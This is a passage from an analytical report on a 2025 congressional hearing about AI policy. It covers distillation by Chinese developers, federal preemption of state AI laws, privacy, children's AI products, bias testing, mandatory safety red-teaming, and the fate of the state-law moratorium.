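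Wang told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that such standards would "totally eliminate" some of the risks from Chinese models. That is an overstatement, because a standard keeps out a dangerous model only where governments enforce it, and people can download many Chinese models for free. There is still a good, more modest case for the plan, because countries that lack the staff to test AI themselves may well adopt whichever tests are available. Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, pointed out that the plan also depends on allies whom the administration was fighting over trade.

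The idea kept some Republican support. In January 2026, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, praised NIST's record of voluntary standards and of independent tests "that the private sector can trust" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*).

### Free Chinese models and distillation

Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, worried that Chinese companies had used Americans' personal data and misused American AI services to train their models. Schmidt told him the problem was worse, because the Chinese models were free, easy to spread and very hard to regulate. He expected Congress to eventually regulate American companies fairly heavily, though he said he wasn't calling for it. Those rules would not cover models that anyone can download from China.

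He also explained distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the older one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Schmidt said there was "lots of evidence" that Chinese developers had done this, but added that "we don't really know." The industry had not found a way to prevent it.

Schmidt's answer to Bilirakis was "more offense, not more defense," by which he meant that American companies should invest enough to stay ahead. He also argued in writing for strong open models from the West, so that closed American systems would not leave the field to China. But staying ahead doesn't prevent distillation, because as long as a company sells access to its best model, each improvement also gives its rivals a better model to learn from. To the extent that distillation works, rivals can close a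 six-month lead more easily than Schmidt told Weber.

### Where the witnesses disagreed with the administration

Schmidt's plan for staying ahead also depended on people and institutions that the administration was cutting back. He had supported the CHIPS Act because he thought the country had made a mistake by leaving chip manufacturing 25 years earlier, and returning would cost money. He said a plant that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, built in Arizona had cost four times as much as one in Taiwan. Bhatia gave a much smaller gap, 35 to 45 percent, for American factories in general, and neither man explained the difference.

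Turk said that slowing or canceling the law's funding would put the country "right back where we were." Bhatia was more careful when Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who helped write the original bill, asked him what dismantling the program would do. He praised a new executive order meant to speed up large projects, and agreed that he didn't want any delay only when she pressed him. Micron later got part of what it had asked for when the July 2025 tax law raised the 48D credit for chip factories to 35 percent but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026.

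Schmidt was much blunter about research. Universities receive money on top of a medical research grant for indirect costs, such as laboratories and administration, and the Trump administration wanted to cap it at 15 percent of the grant. A federal judge had blocked the cap days earlier, but Schmidt said the policy was already hurting American science. He told Trahan that the wider damage to research would harm the country "for the next 50 years." He said that if the administration objected to particular programs, it should cut those.

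Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised immigration by citing *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar systems. He said seven of its eight authors were immigrants and the eighth was the grandson of refugees. Schmidt, who was Google's executive chairman at the time, admitted he hadn't noticed the paper when it came out. He said people were now leaving American AI companies for London because they could no longer work in the United States, which he called "insane."

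Auchincloss then asked whether America could beat China in AI if President Trump continued his approach to universities and to immigrants, especially students. Schmidt said, "No." A national commission on AI that he had chaired found that researchers born in China often contributed to the most important papers. If the United States drove them out and they went to China, he said, "the leadership literally moves."

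Guthrie did not dispute any of this. He said he had invited Schmidt to tell members what they needed to hear, and that they had probably all heard things that didn't fit their ideology.

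## What did they say about state AI laws, privacy and safety testing?

Guthrie said the country needed the right regulatory framework as well as more energy, and Wang was the witness who proposed one. He asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole, and to replace the states' AI laws with a single federal standard. No other witness argued against him, although Turk wanted a safety requirement that Wang had not asked for.

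### One federal standard

In his written statement, Wang compared AI to a laptop, which people can use for research or for hacking. The government goes after the hacking without regulating the laptop. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked what the federal standards should contain. Wang said that fields such as medicine, finance and insurance might need stricter controls on AI, while the core technology should be free to advance elsewhere. He told Obernolte that regulators could often apply the rules those industries already have, and that federal agencies would look for gaps and fill them.

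Wang wanted a single set of rules because a developer often trains one large model and sells it across many industries and states, so 50 different laws could apply to the same product. He wrote that states had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions and different ways for companies to prove compliance. He told Obernolte that American companies would spend their time on compliance while Chinese companies raced ahead.

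According to the committee's transcript, Obernolte replied that 958 AI bills were pending in state legislatures and that he expected several thousand by the end of the year. He thought Scale had the lawyers to deal with them, but two people at Caltech trying to start the next Scale did not.

That is a good argument for a single standard, because legal costs are hardest on the smallest companies. The number of bills is weaker evidence, since most bills never become law and many deal with narrow subjects such as fake election videos. The comparison with China also needs qualifying, because a state can apply its laws to Chinese companies that do business in the state too, though it would struggle to control models that people download for free.

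Obernolte also said that the House's bipartisan AI task force, which he had co-chaired, completely agreed with Wang. The task force had recommended regulating outcomes rather than tools. But its December 2024 report was more cautious about preemption. It described drawbacks as well as benefits and recommended a study of existing rules in each sector.

Wang's two proposals are also hard to combine. States do most insurance regulation and license doctors, so if existing regulators write the AI rules for those fields, there could still be 50 sets of rules. Congress could reconcile the two by preempting only state laws on how companies develop models, leaving states to regulate how insurers and hospitals use them. Wang did not make that distinction. He told Obernolte that the industry needed one clear federal standard, "whatever it may be."

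Peters, a Democrat, supported preemption more strongly than any other member. He said that as a Californian he did not want AI to end up like privacy, with "38 different standards across the country." About 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by then, so he was probably counting narrower laws too. He told the committee not to be afraid to use its power.

Fulcher, a Republican, was more hesitant. He warned Wang and his colleagues to be careful what they asked for, because the federal government could be a friend or "a very ugly big brother." This is a real objection to a single standard, because a bad federal standard would apply everywhere, while other states can see the results of one state's bad AI law and avoid copying it.

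### The case for state laws

No witness at the hearing argued against preempting state AI laws. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, later did so before the House Judiciary Committee, calling preemption reckless. He argued that AI is a group of related technologies that are still changing, so defining it now for one broad federal law would be impractical at best. He also argued that people will not widely adopt AI until they trust it, and that state laws help build that trust.

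His first argument also counts against state laws, since a definition in a California law can go out of date as quickly as one in a federal law. But 50 state legislatures can correct the mistake, and Congress is slow to revise its technology laws. For example, its main law on children's online privacy dates from 1998.

The argument about trust is harder to test. Turk similarly told DeGette that without guardrails Americans would lose trust in AI, which would not help the country compete with China. If this argument is right, some regulation would help the United States in the race Wang wanted it to win.

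### Would a privacy law come first?

The privacy law that Pallone wanted first would be based on data minimization, which limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Under a strict version, a shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel could not also use it to train an AI model. Such a rule would limit the personal data that goes into AI systems, whereas Wang's approach mostly concerns how people use those systems.

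Turk came closest to Pallone's position. He told Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, that Americans should control their own information and that regulations should keep companies from feeding it into AI models inappropriately.

Trahan asked Wang how important privacy protections were as a guardrail for AI. He said Scale strongly supported Congress's wish to pass a privacy law, and that the critical thing was to have one framework instead of many. Trahan's question had mentioned data minimization, which would matter a great deal to a company that sells training data, but Wang did not say whether the framework should include it.

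Trahan said the committee had repeatedly come close to passing a privacy law. In July 2022, it voted 53 to 2 for a bill based on data minimization, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians feared losing stronger protections under their own law. A federal privacy law can either let states add protections or prevent them from doing so. Wang's single framework would have to prevent them, so Californians would need to know how strict it was before they could support it.

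Republicans worried more that regulation would go too far. Dunn said a member of the European Parliament who had led work on the EU's privacy law had told him, "Don't do what we did." Schmidt also saw a drawback to privacy rules, telling Buddy Carter that many health start-ups could not get the data they needed. He suggested letting people opt out of some privacy protections so that researchers could pool their records. This need not conflict with data minimization, as long as patients know what the research is for and agree to it.

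Dingell asked Schmidt whether companies had meaningful incentives to protect personal data, and whether a federal law with strong data minimization would work better than the existing mix of state laws and voluntary standards. Schmidt didn't address incentives, but said the industry generally thought a single privacy law would be a good outcome, though it would be very hard to achieve. He said Congress would do better to work on the most extreme cases first, and gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an example.

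Schmidt's advice was realistic, since the House passed that bill 409 to 2 on April 28 and Trump signed it on May 19. The law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of someone without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. But it doesn't regulate the personal data that companies collect, so more laws like it would not give Pallone what he wanted.

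### Children and AI companions

Schmidt had given the example of an AI teddy bear that learns and changes as a child grows up. Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, asked him what companies were doing to design such products safely. Schmidt said every company was concerned about the problem, partly for moral reasons and partly because harming children is bad for business, but he did not name anything a company had done.

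Ruiz answered that companies often design their systems to keep children online longer so they can collect more data and show more advertisements. If so, companies can profit from designs that harm children, at least for a while, and their own interests won't be enough to keep children safe.

Schmidt suggested raising the age in the 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act from 13 to 16. He also suggested revising Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, to reduce the worst harms.

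The 1998 law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. It does not require people to be 13 to go online, as Schmidt said, though many services ban younger children to avoid having to ask for consent. Raising the age to 16 would give 13- to 15-year-olds the same protection. That protection could limit what the teddy bear records, but it would not control what the bear says. Changing Section 230 might not help much either, because the bear's words come from the company's own AI and not from another user.

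### Bias, and the government's own use of data

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who had served on the AI task force, spent most of her time on discrimination. She said facial recognition had repeatedly misidentified people of color, leading to false accusations. She also said that medical AI can misdiagnose them because its training data includes too few of them, and that lenders, which increasingly rely on algorithms, deny Black applicants mortgages at higher rates.

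The mortgage figures alone don't prove that an algorithm is biased, because applicants also differ in income, debt and credit history. A tester could learn more by giving the system pairs of applications that match on those points and comparing the decisions. Clarke wanted companies to test for bias before using a system and regularly afterwards. Turk agreed that the country needed such protections. Clarke did not ask Schmidt or Wang, who knew more about what the tests would involve.

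Clarke's claim that "lines of code remain exempt from our antidiscrimination laws" is too strong. A lender that uses software to discriminate illegally is still breaking the law. But the discrimination is harder to prove when nobody outside the company can see how the software works. Under a legal approach called disparate impact, people can challenge a practice that hurts one group much more than others without proving intent. Two weeks after the hearing, Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which made Clarke's call for testing more important.

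Menendez complained about the government's use of tax records two days after the IRS agreed to share some taxpayers' information with immigration authorities. The kind of privacy law Pallone described might not prevent such sharing, because he was talking about limits on companies.

### Required testing or a "light touch"?

Turk wanted the law to require companies that develop advanced AI to have their models red-teamed by government experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons before release. The experts would try to make a model help with such a weapon so that the company could fix the faults. Turk noted in writing that some companies already cooperated voluntarily.

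He argued that companies have a profit motive and lack the necessary expertise. The second reason is particularly strong for nuclear weapons, because much of what a tester would need to know is classified. He also told Schakowsky that once a model is public, it is "incredibly difficult" to bring back. This weakens Wang's laptop comparison, because punishing misuse afterwards works well enough for ordinary hacking but would do little to repair the harm from a biological attack.

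In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Turk's plan would have gone further than Biden's order, because government experts would have taken part in the testing.

Schmidt had asked for "light touch" regulation of cyber and biological threats, and Latta asked him what that meant. Schmidt first said the government should find out, at the secret and top-secret levels, what China was doing, which would require nothing of American companies. He then said an agreement that let the government know what those companies were doing would probably be good. He thought they were already working hard to keep their models safe, and said he belonged to a group that discussed the subject informally every week.

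Turk's plan would require much more of a company than Schmidt's. The company would have to give government experts access to its model and wait for them to finish before releasing it. Under Schmidt's plan, it would only have to tell the government about its work, and perhaps only if it had signed a voluntary agreement. Cooperative companies might not notice much difference, but if signing were voluntary, a company in a hurry could refuse.

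Neither man said what should happen if a model failed. Turk spoke of vetting models before they come out, which suggests that the government could delay a release, but he did not say whether it could block one, which models the rule would cover or how long a test could take. He did say that testing had to be efficient. That would depend on having enough experts, because a required test without enough people to run it could hold up American companies for months. Turk told Ruiz that getting rid of the experts at the national laboratories would be a national security concern.

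Turk still had the better argument about the most dangerous capabilities. Officials would learn from Schmidt's agreement what a company was doing, but they would also need to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon, and the company might not know that itself.

### The moratorium on state laws

The committee's next step on state laws went further than Wang's proposal. The idea had reached the committee before Wang testified. On April 3, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street, urged the committee's privacy working group to consider a pause in AI regulation (Thierer, 2025, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*).

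On May 13 and 14, the committee debated its part of the Republican tax and spending bill. The text included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for some laws, including those that make AI easier to deploy. The committee approved the text 30 to 24, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against. Peters voted no, but the text also contained large cuts to Medicaid, so his vote doesn't show that he had changed his mind about preemption.

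NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, applauded the committee and said the country needed "smart, unified policy" in place of 50 conflicting laws. But the moratorium would have suspended many state laws without putting anything in their place. That made it much harder to defend than Wang's proposal, which asked Congress to replace the states' standards with a federal one.

A week later, on May 21, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. The witnesses included Thierer and Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, called for "clear, enforceable rules" and warned against a "deregulatory race to the bottom." By then the committee had approved the moratorium, and the House passed the whole bill the next day, 215 to 214.

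The moratorium failed in the Senate. Senators can use the rules for budget bills to remove provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him but then withdrew her support, saying it did not protect children and artists well enough. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

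Supporters of preemption kept pushing for it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. On September 18, Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress needed to "act promptly" on a national framework, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. Later that month, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law is fairly close to Schmidt's idea of keeping the government informed, but it is compulsory and comes from a state. In December, House Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill.

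On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those burdensome laws. In the order, he criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the problem Clarke had raised at the hearing. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump also asked for a bill that would preempt state AI laws except those on child safety.

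Obernolte warned at the April hearing that Congress had only "a limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead. In January 2026, he opened a hearing of the House Science subcommittee he chairs by saying it was critical for Congress to enact "an appropriate federal framework," according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.
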